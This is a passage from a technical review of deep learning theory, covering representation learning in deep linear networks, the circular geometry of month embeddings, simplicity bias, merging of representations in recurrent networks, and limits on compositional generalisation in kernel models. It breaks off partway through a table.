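The exact solution requires linear units, uncorrelated inputs, a small learning rate and small starting weights. Linear units cannot make the effect of one input depend on another, as the meaning of a word depends on its context. Photographs and sentences are correlated as inputs, unlike the four animals. The solution also does not describe a network that has already learned a lot when training starts, as in fine-tuning or when a new task shares modes with an earlier one.

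Saxe and colleagues compare their solution with a nonlinear network that had learned facts about plants and animals. Both separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species. The evidence is that two diagrams look similar, which supports the order of learning but not the exact curves. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also treats deep linear networks as an idealised setting that gives intuition about realistic ones.

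### Word embeddings and the calendar

Closely related mathematics governs word embeddings, which are vectors that an algorithm assigns to words according to how often they occur near one another. For two words i and j, let P_ij be the probability that they occur together in a short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j their separate probabilities. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work with the matrix

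M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / [½(P_ij + P_iP_j)]

An entry of M is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they occur together twice as often. Earlier work summarised by Karkada and colleagues showed that training word2vec, a widely used embedding algorithm, is approximately equivalent to fitting vectors whose dot products reproduce M. If the vectors have d dimensions, the best fit keeps the d strongest eigenvectors of M and drops the rest. A word's coordinate along an eigenvector is the word's entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue's size, just as an animal's hidden coordinate was its entry in v times √a.

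Karkada and colleagues used this to explain a striking finding about language models, that their representations of the twelve months lie roughly on a circle. They start from a symmetry in the text, namely that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them and not on where in the year they fall. A version with four seasons shows why this produces a circle. Let M be 1 between a season and itself, 0.5 between neighbouring seasons and 0 between opposite ones. One eigenvector is the same for all seasons, and subtracting the average vector removes it. Two others have eigenvalue 1, one contrasting spring with autumn and the other summer with winter. The fourth has eigenvalue 0. The seasons therefore have these coordinates:

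| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring against autumn | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Summer against winter | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

The four points lie on a circle in calendar order. With more words, the eigenvectors become sine and cosine waves. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so they dominate the shape and the faster ones add ripples. The theory predicts an open curve for years because they do not repeat. For places, it predicts that the leading directions vary slowly across the map, which is why a simple linear formula can recover latitude and longitude from the vectors.

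Karkada and colleagues tested the predictions on word embeddings they computed from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, and on the internal activity of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They also examined the US states in EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole texts into vectors. The shapes largely matched the predictions, and many of the departures have clear causes. For example, *May* is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, and the years of the two world wars make kinks in the curve formed by the years because so many articles discuss them.

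The agreement is only approximate. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute sizes. For the states, Karkada and colleagues chose the theory's parameters by eye, although they report that the result hardly depends on this choice. They also left out the strongest direction in Gemma's representations of the states, which reflected whether a name consists of two tokens, as *New York* does.

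To test whether the co-occurrences of the months cause the circle, Karkada and colleagues set every entry of M between two months to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal, such as *ski*, which goes with December, and *beach*, which goes with August. The twelve months and ten such words were enough to restore the circle, but number words from *one* to *seventeen* did not put the months in order.

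Three words show how this can happen. Let M be 1 between every word and itself, 1 between *ski* and each of *December* and *January*, and 0 between the two months. A one-dimensional embedding keeps only the strongest eigenvector, which gives the two months identical vectors with a dot product of 0.60, although their entry in M is 0. A second dimension lowers the dot product to 0.10. The limit on dimensions therefore helps to create the similarity, because it forces the embedding to keep the strong patterns that many words share and give up the details of individual pairs. (Networks can also fit in extra features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.)

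The experiment shows that two words can get similar vectors without occurring together more often than chance, as long as they occur with the same other words. But it altered the matrix that the word embeddings were computed from. Nobody retrained Gemma on text without those co-occurrences, so the evidence for the language model is still only that the predicted and observed shapes match.

### Simple statistics first in nonlinear networks

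A language model learns much more than which pairs of words go together, yet its representations resemble those of a word embedding. This may be because it learns the pair statistics early in training and builds on them.

Statisticians sort the regularities of a dataset by order. For images, the first order is the average value of each pixel, the second is how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher orders involve three or more pixels at once. A deep linear network with squared loss uses only the first two orders. Nonlinear networks can use higher ones, but *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed that they also learn the low orders first, and called this a distributional simplicity bias. The paper supported this by training networks on sets of artificial images, each set matching real images in more of their statistics than the last.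 Early in training, these networks did about as well on real images as networks trained on real images.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. In one test, they adjusted images from one class so that each pixel had the range of values typical of another class. A photograph of a Pekinese dog with the pixel statistics of goldfish still looks like a dog to a person. In the corresponding test on small photographs, networks assigned the altered images to the new class between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, most often at about 512 steps and less and less as training continued.

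In another test, Belrose and colleagues generated images that had the averages and pairwise correlations of each class but were otherwise as random as possible. To a person, the imitations of photographs look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs, but the networks classified them well early in training and lost this ability later. These tests show what the networks relied on at each stage more directly than a learning curve does, because the experimenters changed particular statistics and left others largely intact. They also show that similarity can cause a network to fail early in training, when it treats images as alike because of their colours and shading, whatever they depict.

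The pattern extends to other kinds of network. Belrose and colleagues proved that, for text, statistics of different orders correspond to the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer sequences. They tested the Pythia language models on artificial text that had only the token or pair frequencies of real text. The models' loss on this text fell early in training, rose, then fell below its earlier low as the models learned to pick up patterns from their input. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same bias in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that language models develop an early subnetwork that predicts each token from the one before it.

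*Position* also raises an alternative explanation. Networks may favour patterns that occur often in their data, and these patterns may happen to be simple, either in nature or because of how people collect data. The deep linear theory is closer to this explanation than to a preference for simplicity itself, since the strength of a mode depends on how much of the data varies along it. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to train networks on data in which complex patterns are more common than simple ones.

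### Do different networks arrive at the same representation?

If the data determine the modes, separately trained networks might end up with the same similarities between inputs. But two networks can give the same outputs with different similarities, and then generalise a new fact differently. In the trained four-animal network, multiplying every hidden coordinate along the robin–sparrow mode by 10 and dividing the output weights applied to that coordinate by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but changes the cosine between the robin and the sparrow from 0.20 to −0.97. A new fact about the robin, learned only through new output weights, would now spread to the sparrow with the opposite sign.

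Small starting weights make such differences unlikely. Saxe and colleagues proved that networks which solve the same task with the smallest possible weights have identical similarities between their representations of the inputs, even though their individual hidden units differ. In their simulations, two networks that started from small random weights learned nearly the same similarities. Two that started from large weights learned the same outputs but different similarities, presumably because each kept much of its random initial representation.

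Researchers have also found similarities between the representations of large networks with different designs, and even between those of networks and brains. In a 2024 paper, Huh and colleagues called the claim that models converge in this way the Platonic representation hypothesis. Simon and colleagues list shared representations among the phenomena a theory of deep learning should explain, but researchers have not settled how far the convergence goes.

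Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, argue that perfect agreement should be the default, whereas the original hypothesis predicted only some positive similarity. They analyse two deep linear networks whose inputs and outputs have gone through different fixed transformations. Both are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. They prove that in the solution this training favours, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. This happens because random batches make the gradients fluctuate, and among weights that give the same outputs, training drifts towards those with the smallest fluctuations.

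Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, destroys the agreement between networks in Ziyin and colleagues' own theory. This is consistent with Saxe and colleagues, for whom small weights produced agreement, because they compared networks with identical inputs. When each network receives a differently transformed version of the data, the smallest weights depend on the transformation.

Ziyin and colleagues report experiments in which two six-layer networks trained on differently transformed images of handwritten digits were perfectly aligned, whether their units were linear or nonlinear. Two large image models of different sizes were clearly but only partly aligned, and more so in their later layers. Both were vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so their alignment could come from similar data, similar design or both.

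## When different inputs come to share one representation

In the four-animal network, the robin and the sparrow began with almost the same representation and moved apart because each has a property of its own. If they had shared every property, nothing in training would have separated them. *When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) extends this reasoning to nonlinear networks by following only two inputs at a time.

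### Following two inputs

Van Rossem and Saxe split the network at one hidden layer. The layers up to and including that one form the encoder, which turns an input into a representation, and the remaining layers form the decoder, which turns the representation into an output. In a nonlinear network both functions are curved, but a short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. So if two inputs have nearby representations, the encoder multiplies the distance between the inputs by roughly some factor E, and the decoder multiplies the distance between the representations by some factor D.

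The main assumption is that gradient descent can adjust these two local maps freely, which is roughly true in a large, flexible network. The architecture then matters only through two time constants, τ_h for the encoder and τ_y for the decoder, where a larger constant means slower learning. Locally, the mathematics is the same as for a deep linear network with one hidden layer.

Let X be the distance between the inputs and H the distance between their representations. Let u be the difference between the network's two outputs and u* the difference between the two targets. If the representations only move straight towards or away from each other, then

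dH²/dt = −(X²/τ_h) w, where w = u · (u − u*)

When the outputs differ in the right direction but by too little, w is negative and the representations move apart, and when they differ by too much, w is positive and the representations move together. If the targets are equal, u* is zero and w cannot be negative, so the representations can only move together.

Suppose both inputs should give 1, but the network gives 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Gradient descent can raise the second output by changing the decoder, or by moving the second representation towards the first, where the output is already correct. It generally does both.

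### Where the two points end up

The theory has one stable end state. With Y for the distance between the targets, it is

H² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B = √(τ_y/τ_h) × X × Y

A = X² (E² − (τ_y/τ_h) D²)

where E and D have their values from before training. If the initial weights are small, E and D are close to zero, A almost vanishes and H² equals B. The final distance then depends on the inputs and the targets. If the initial weights are large, A dominates, so the final distance depends on the inputs and the random start. These two cases correspond to the rich and lazy regimes.

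The product in B has a simple explanation when the time constants are equal. From a small start, E and D grow together, like the two layers of the deep linear network. The outputs are correct when E × D = Y/X, so each factor ends at √(Y/X), and the distance between the representations is X × √(Y/X) = √(XY). The table gives this distance for three pairs of inputs, along with the result of a large start with E = 3 and D = 1:

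| Input distance | Target distance | Final H, small start | Final H, large start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 11.3 |

With a small initialisation, the representations of the pair with equal targets merge. The representations in the other two pairs end up equally far apart, although one pair has similar inputs with very different targets and the other has very different inputs with similar targets. In the first pair, the encoder doubles the distance from 1 to 2 and the decoder doubles it again to 4, while in the second, both halve it, from 4 to 2 and then to 1. Neither input similarity nor target similarity is enough to predict how similar the representations will be. With a large initialisation, the final distances between representations mostly follow the distances between inputs.

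A pair of inputs with equal targets may not merge. When Y is zero, H² ends at A if A is positive and at zero otherwise. In the large-start example, the distance only falls from 3 to 2.8. With E = 1 and D = 3, A is negative and the pair merges completely. With E = 0.03 and D = 0.01, the distance falls from 0.03 to 0.028. A pair like this counts as merged mainly because it stays close together while pairs with different targets move apart.

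### Tests of the two-point theory

Van Rossem and Saxe first trained networks on just two examples. Their default network had 20 layers of 500 units, and they varied it by adding convolutions, skip connections or dropout, making it shallower or narrower, and changing the nonlinearity. After they fitted the two time constants, the theory matched the curves for H², for the difference between the outputs and for w in every variant. A theory with two adjustable constants might fit almost any smooth curve, so they also tried four altered versions of the equations on the default network. These gave squared errors between 2.99 and 16.61, compared with 0.92 for the original equations.

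A harder test used four examples of the XOR task, in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same target, as do (0, 1) and (1, 0). Starting from small weights, the default network merged the representations within both pairs. The theory had predicted this using the constants from the two-example experiment. A network with a single hidden layer merged only one of the pairs, presumably because it was not flexible enough.

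On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, van Rossem and Saxe compared the predicted and actual distances between 100 images, averaged over 50 training runs. The correlation was 0.70, but it fell to 0.51 when pairs showing the same digit were excluded. Much of the agreement comes from images of the same digit ending up close together, which many other theories would also predict.

The theory calculates distances between representations one pair at a time, so the distances may be inconsistent with each other. The predictions for MNIST therefore also needed a correction, which van Rossem and Saxe call somewhat arbitrary. For example, suppose three inputs lie on a line at 0, 3 and 4, and the first two have target 0 while the third has target 1. With equal time constants and small initial weights, the theory predicts that the first two merge, but also that their distances from the third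 are 2 and 1, which is impossible if they are at the same point. This is the theory's main weakness, and van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory to large datasets.

The linear approximation also fails when very large initial weights put the representations far apart from the start, and in the first half of the 20-layer network, where the layers have not yet brought the two inputs close together. When van Rossem and Saxe trained with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, the theory described the course of training poorly but still predicted the final structure well.

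### How merging lets a network count beyond its training data

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the previous state and the current symbol, then computes its output from the new state. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained such a network on the streaming parity task. The input is a sequence of zeros and ones, and the correct output is 0 if the number of ones so far is even and 1 if it is odd. The training set contained all sequences of up to ten symbols. The trained network also gave correct answers for sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

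Interpolation between similar training examples cannot easily explain this, since no training sequence is nearly as long. The network generalises because different histories come to share a hidden state. The sequences 11 and 0 both contain an even number of ones, so any continuation has the same correct outputs after either. If both produce the same hidden state, the network will also give the same outputs for that continuation after either.

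Enough mergers of this kind determine the network's behaviour on sequences of any length. If every history of three symbols shares its state with a shorter history of the same parity, adding a fourth symbol leads to the same state as adding that symbol to the shorter history. That extended history has at most three symbols, so the network already has the right answer for it. The same argument covers the fifth symbol and all later ones. The network has become a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states (parity needs only two) and a rule for moving between them.

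Van Rossem and Saxe extracted the automaton after each epoch, counting hidden states within a small distance of each other as one. At first the automaton had few states and its outputs were random. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each training sequence. As the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and once their number was finite, the loss dropped on sequences of every length at the same time. In each of the 103,460 pairs that merged, both members had the same correct outputs for every possible continuation.

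An adapted version of the two-point theory predicts which histories merge. They must have equal targets after every continuation they share in the training data, and they must satisfy

C < N × G^(n−m)

Here N is the number of shared continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter history. G is the average factor, below 1, by which each step of the untrained network shrinks distances, and C is an unknown constant. If G = 0.5 and n = 0, the power of G is 4 for histories of two symbols and 256 for histories of eight. Longer histories merge more easily because more steps have brought their states closer together. Many short histories therefore stay separate, and the final automaton had far more than two states, although it gave the same outputs as the two-state version.

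The condition also implies that representations merge only with enough data and small enough initial weights. When van Rossem and Saxe varied both, accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from chance to 100% at a sharp boundary, even though every network had learned its training set. They did not manipulate the mergers directly. But identical states in a recurrent network always produce identical outputs when the same symbols follow, so here similar representations cause generalisation.

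The result does not directly apply to transformers, the design behind most language models, because they do not pass a single hidden state from one symbol to the next. In a small transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging of hidden representations, but they did find a similar pattern in its attention, the weights that determine how much each position uses information from the others.

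### When merging is an error

Whether the representations of two inputs merge depends on their targets in the training data, which may be the same even if the inputs need different outputs outside it. Suppose the correct output is 0 until a sequence has contained twelve ones, and 1 from then on. If the training sequences have at most ten symbols, every target is 0. A history with nine ones can then merge with a history with none, and the network may keep outputting 0 however many ones follow. Van Rossem and Saxe's criterion for learning the right automaton is that the training set contains all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states the task needs, which is two for parity and 13 for this invented task.

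If the training questions concern only feathers, beaks and eggs, the robin and the penguin have equal targets, so the theory predicts that their representations will also merge from small initial weights. No decoder can separate two inputs with identical representations, so the network would then have to change its encoder to learn that the robin flies and the penguin doesn't.

The training loss cannot show which shared representations are errors, because a network can represent inputs with equal targets identically and still give the correct training answers. Whether a shared representation is useful depends on questions outside the training data.

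### Judging resemblance and telling items apart

Representations can also cause confusion when they overlap without merging. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026) analysed this in *Bound by Semanticity* using two tasks. In both, a model sees several items and a further item, the probe, and chooses one of the several items with probability proportional to its similarity to the probe. In the similarity task, the correct choice is the item nearest to the probe, and p_S is the probability of choosing it. In the identification task, the probe is identical to one of the items, and p_I is the probability of choosing that item.

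The simplest version of the theory sets the similarity of two items to 1 if they are within a certain distance of each other and to 0 otherwise. Let b be the share of all possible items that lie within this range of a given item, and assume that b is the same everywhere. With two items, the model answers the similarity question correctly whenever exactly one of them is in range of the probe, which has probability 2b(1 − b). Otherwise it has to guess. In the identification task, it has to guess only if the wrong item is also in range, which has probability b. Therefore

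p_S = ½ + b − b² and p_I = 1 − b/2

| Share in range (b) | Similarity (p_S) | Identification (p_I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Up to b = 0.5, broader similarity improves judgments of resemblance but makes identification worse. Beyond that, it makes both worse. If b varies across the space, p_S falls by the variance of b.

Identification gets harder as the number of items grows. With n items, the probability of identifying the right one is p_I = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb), which is close to 1/(nb) when n is large. At b = 0.5, this probability is 75% with two items, 47% with four and 20% with ten. At b = 0.1, it is still 65% with ten.

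The trade-off depends on the limited range, although Nurisso and colleagues call it universal. If similarity decays exponentially and the model can compare even tiny values exactly, a steeper decay improves performance on both tasks, and both probabilities approach 1. The trade-off appears when the model cannot tell low similarities apart because of noise, limited numerical precision or units that set negative values to zero.

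A small network with 50 inputs and ten hidden units developed such a limit during training. When Nurisso and colleagues trained it only to reproduce its inputs, identification improved but similarity judgments did not. When they trained it to judge distances between points on a circle, both improved at first. The range of similarity then shrank, so identification kept improving while similarity judgments got worse. Learned similarity fell roughly linearly with distance, and a version of the theory with linear decay fitted the results well. That version has a milder trade-off, with p_I = 1 − 0.31b.

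In a larger test, Nurisso and colleagues fine-tuned a convolutional network, a common type of image model, on photographs of 200 bird species. They combined a loss for identifying species, weighted by 1 − α, with a loss for matching evolutionary relatedness, weighted by α. At intermediate ranges of similarity, a high α improved judgments of relatedness by up to 25% and typically reduced identification by 10 to 20%. Raising α also reduces the training for identification, so this is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it seems. Near one particular value of the range, moderate values of α improved both tasks compared with training for identification alone.

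The evidence from large models is less direct. Nurisso and colleagues showed two vision-language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, pictures with a black shape near each corner and a red cross at a random position, and asked which shape was closest to the cross. Both models were accurate when the cross was near a shape and less accurate when it was farther away. A limited range of similarity would produce this pattern, but crosses far from every shape also tend to be almost equally far from several of them, which makes the question harder for any system. In another test, with 4 to 12 coloured squares, the models became less accurate at identifying a colour as the number of squares rose. Nurisso and colleagues could fit the formula for n items to this decline by choosing b to match it.

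When three small language models were asked which person was born in a given year, their accuracy fell slowly, without the same steep decline, and remained good with up to 100 people in the question. The models may only need to find the same digits in the text, however similar the years are. Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that they have demonstrated the trade-off directly only in the small network and the bird network. Their theory also treats each item as a single point, so it does not cover representations that a network builds by combining simpler parts.

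## Why combinations of familiar parts are handled correctly or wrongly

Compositional generalisation is the ability to respond correctly to new combinations of familiar parts, such as a blue square after training on red circles, red squares and blue circles. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, showed that a learner with a fixed kernel can respond to a new combination only by adding up what it has learned about the parts and about smaller combinations of them. Such sums can produce the correct answers for some tasks but not for others.

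### Similarity that depends only on shared parts

Each input in the theory consists of a fixed number of parts, such as a colour and a shape. Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation compositionally structured if the dot product between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. The simplest representation of this kind has one unit for every colour and one for every shape, so a red circle activates two units.

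The definition excludes any similarity between the parts themselves. If orange were more similar to red than to blue, a network could get orange squares right by treating them like red squares, without combining colour and shape.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also show that an infinitely wide network with random weights preserves this structure. The similarity of two inputs in each layer depends only on their similarity in the layer below, so pairs of inputs that start out equally similar remain so. The neural tangent kernel of such a network also preserves the structure, so the theory covers lazy training.

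### Why a fixed kernel can only add

With two parts, the similarities in kernel regression's weighted sum can take only three values: κ₂ for identical inputs, κ₁ for inputs that share one part, and κ₀ for inputs that share none. No training example shares both parts with a new combination, so the answer for the blue square is

f(blue square) = κ₀ × (sum of all weights) + (κ₁ − κ₀) × (sum of the weights of blue examples) + (κ₁ − κ₀) × (sum of the weights of square examples)

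The first term is the same for every input, the second depends only on the colour, and the third depends only on the shape. The answer to any new combination therefore has the form f₁(colour) + f₂(shape).

For a training input, the only training example that shares both parts is the input itself. It adds a term f₁₂(colour, shape) specific to that conjunction, or combination of parts. If the representation responds to conjunctions at all, this term lets the model fit any set of training answers, so a low training loss is not evidence that the model can answer new combinations.

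The general theorem covers inputs with any number of parts. The answer to an input is the sum of one value for each of its parts and conjunctions that occurred in training. If an input has three parts and only the first two occurred together in training, the answer is f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₁₂. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

### Ordering is possible, equivalence is not

Symbolic addition is one task that fits this form. Each input is a pair of symbols with hidden values, and the correct answer is the sum of those values. Another is transitive ordering, in which a learner trains on A > B and B > C and has to infer A > C. A kernel model can give each item a rank and answer with the first item's rank minus the second's.

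Transitive equivalence sounds almost the same. The learner trains on A = B and B = C and has to infer A = C. Suppose that A, B and C form one class and D, E and F another, that a positive output means "same" and a negative one "different", and that the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all new. If every answer is a value for the first item plus a value for the second, then

f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

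because both sides add up the same four values. Correct answers would make the left side positive and the right side negative. No amount of training on other pairs can remove the contradiction as long as the kernel stays fixed.

The same limit rules out multiplying two hidden values, and it rules out XOR when the learner has to infer which symbols count as true. It allows "and" and "or" because a threshold on a sum can express them.

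### The memorisation leak

A kernel model can also get an additive task wrong. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, the symbols stand for the values −4 to 4, and the training set contains every pair that includes a 0. The model learns that 3 + 0 = 3 and 0 + 2 = 2, and is then tested on sums such as 3 + 2.

What it answers depends on the salience S of the single parts, defined for two parts as

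S = (κ₁ − κ₀) / (κ₂ − κ₀)

S is the share of the representation that each of the two parts takes up. Their conjunction takes up the rest, 1 − 2S. If S = 0.4, each part takes up 40% and the conjunction takes up 20%.

At this salience the model fits 3 + 0 = 3 exactly, but it assigns only 2 of the 3 to the symbol for 3 and the remaining 1 to the conjunction of 3 with 0. It also splits the 2 in 0 + 2 = 2 into 1.33 for the symbol for 2 and 0.67 for the conjunction of 0 with 2. Neither conjunction occurs in 3 + 2, so only the symbols' values contribute, and the model's answer is 2 + 1.33 = 3.33 instead of 5.

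Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and spreading an answer over all the units that could contribute keeps this sum small. If the hidden values average zero, both overall and among the p values that the training pairs are built around, every test answer shrinks by the factor

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

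In the example, p is 1 because every training pair contains a 0. If the training set contained every pair with a −1, 0 or 1, p would be 3.

| p | S = 0.2 | S = 0.4 | S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 1 |

A larger p helps because each symbol occurs with several partners. A value stored for the symbol applies to all those pairs, while a value stored for a conjunction applies to only one. Repeating the same pairs would not change m. It also does not matter whether the test values lie between the training values or beyond them.

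The leak shrinks every answer by the same factor, which preserves their order and sign, so it is harmless if only the order or sign matters. But the leak grows as the representation becomes more conjunctive, as it does in random networks when layers are added. With ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the full conjunction's share approaches 100% as depth increases. The network then works as a look-up table and doesn't generalise to new combinations.

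Image models show a pattern that fits the role of p. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on unseen combinations in basic settings, and that more data of the same kind did not close the gap. Accuracy improved when the number of classes rose and the dataset stayed the same size. The leak may explain this improvement, but having more classes may also change what the networks learn to represent.

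### The shortcut bias

In another failure, a correct additive solution exists but the network learns a different one. Lippl and Stachenfeld demonstrate this with a context-dependence task. Each input consists of a context and two features. The first feature determines whether the answer is category 1 or 2 in context 1, and the second feature determines it in context 2. Each feature has six values, three for each category.

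A kernel model can solve this by storing a value for each conjunction of a context with a feature. In context 1, the values for conjunctions with the first feature give the answer and those for conjunctions with the second are zero. In context 2, the reverse is true. The model can then handle two features that have never occurred together, provided each has occurred in both contexts.

The test inputs come from the nine pairs of features, out of 36, in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. Leaving such pairs out of training unbalances the data. If all nine are left out, the first feature points to category 1 in 18 of the remaining 27 pairs. A learner that always answers "category 1" in context 1 is then right two thirds of the time. By symmetry, always answering "category 2" in context 2 is equally accurate.

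| Split | Feature pairs left out | Training data that context alone predicts |
|---|---|---|
| CD-1 | 1 | 18/35 (51%) |
| CD-2 | 4 | 9/16 (56%) |
| CD-3 | 9 | 2/3 (67%) |

This shortcut is always wrong on the pairs left out. The correct answer for those pairs is category 2 in context 1 and category 1 in context 2.

In Lippl and Stachenfeld's calculations, each kernel model got either all or none of a split's test inputs right. Most passed CD-1 and CD-2. On CD-3, a model succeeded only if its representation gave conjunctions of two parts a high salience compared with single parts. The failing models put large weights on the context alone, which covers two thirds of the training data, and on conjunctions of all three parts, which let them memorise the rest.

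The salience depends on the network's depth and nonlinearity, so two networks with equally well-structured inputs can score 100% and 0% on the same test. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest this is one reason studies disagree about the value of disentangled representations, which code each part separately.

A small change to the task makes it impossible for every kernel model. Suppose two cues both mean "use the first feature", and one of that feature's values has appeared in training with only one of the cues. A kernel model has no stored conjunction of that value with the other cue to add, whereas a learner that treated the two cues as equivalent would easily solve the task.

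### Tests in image networks

Practical networks change their kernels as they train, so the theory doesn't strictly apply to them. Lippl and Stachenfeld still tested it on three kinds of image network: convolutional networks, residual networks (ResNets), which have connections that skip layers, and vision transformers. Each input combined two or three pictures, and each picture's category served as a symbol. The convolutional networks were trained on handwritten digits, and the other two kinds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

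On symbolic addition, the networks' average answers to new combinations were proportional to the correct sums but too small, as the leak predicts. The answers shrank less when the training set was built around more values, and also when the digits were farther apart. Lippl and Stachenfeld had expected the effect of distance because convolutional layers combine nearby pixels, and they confirmed that an intermediate layer of the convolutional networks was more conjunctive for digits that were close together. Moving the digits did not systematically change accuracy on new pictures of familiar combinations, so a general difference in difficulty probably does not explain the effect. The effect of distance was much weaker in the vision transformers.

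On context dependence, all three kinds of network scored above chance on CD-1 and CD-2 and below chance on CD-3. This is the strongest result, because the theory had predicted both this specific error and the split on which it would occur. Sums of values for parts and conjunctions also reproduced the networks' answers well, but this is weaker evidence, because a network that solves an additive task correctly will look additive however it works inside.

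The exact numbers did not match the theory. In the convolutional networks, S changed substantially during training, which rules out a fixed kernel. The amount of shrinkage followed S only roughly. The theory did even worse on 1,800 networks from earlier work on disentangled representations. Averaged over many versions of each task, these networks were close to additive and failed at transitive equivalence, but S did not predict their errors on addition. Their representations contained a lot of similarity that shared parts do not explain, which violates the theory's main assumption.

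### What feature learning changes

If the limit comes from the fixed kernel, a network that changes its representation during training should be able to overcome it. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks with one hidden layer on transitive equivalence. Networks that started with large weights, which keep training lazy, failed on the untrained pairs, while those that started with tiny weights got them right.

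This happens because training from small initial weights favours solutions with few distinct hidden units. Using the same unit for A with B and B with C reduces the number needed, and that unit also responds to A with C. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that each unit in the trained networks had identical weights for equivalent items. Training had therefore made A and C similar although they share no part, much as histories with the same future came to share a state in the recurrent network that learned parity.

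Feature learning also reduced the memorisation leak in some cases. When training included every pair with a −4 or a 4, fully connected networks trained from tiny weights added new pairs perfectly, although the fixed-kernel formula predicts that their answers should shrink. When training covered only pairs with a 0, their answers still shrank. The networks also failed CD-3 through the same context shortcut. Feature learning adapts the representation to the training data, and in CD-3 relying on the context helps fit those data.

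No learning method can reliably infer a combination that the training facts leave open. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, studied this in deep linear networks that give every entity a position and every relation a displacement. If relation x leads from a to b, training adjusts these numbers until the position of a plus the displacement x equals the position of b. Suppose x is 2, y is 3, and relation z should always equal x plus y, which is 5. If every training fact about z concerns entities whose positions no other fact determines, z = 1 fits the facts as well as z = 5 does.

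Rydel trained networks on facts with such a gap, then added one fact that joined the two ends of an observed path. After another 2,000 epochs, networks with one, two and three layers correctly answered 77%, 100% and 100% of the untrained questions about z. Copies trained from the same weights without the extra fact correctly answered 11%, 3% and 3%. The added fact was the only difference, so the comparison isolates its effect well. But these networks are designed to represent relations as displacements, so they only had to learn the size of each displacement, not that relations can be added.

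### An exception to the rule, in language models

Lippl and Stachenfeld named large language models as an untested case. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, have since extended the theory to an ordering task with an exception and tried it on language models. The learner trains on every neighbouring pair among nine items (1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on) and on one exception, 6 beats 4. Since 4 beats 5 and 5 beats 6, the exception creates a loop that no ranking can express. Each comparison appears in both orders, so the learner doesn't have to reverse a fact, which is a separate difficulty for language models.

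The desired behaviour is to memorise the loop and still infer that 3 beats 7. Cheng and Lippl proved that a kernel model answers every untrained pair by comparing two ranks, and that conjunctions correct the trained pairs that the ranks get wrong. In a simplified version, in which conjunctions correct only the loop, the ranks lie between two extremes:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
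|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest corrections | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Smallest ranks | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

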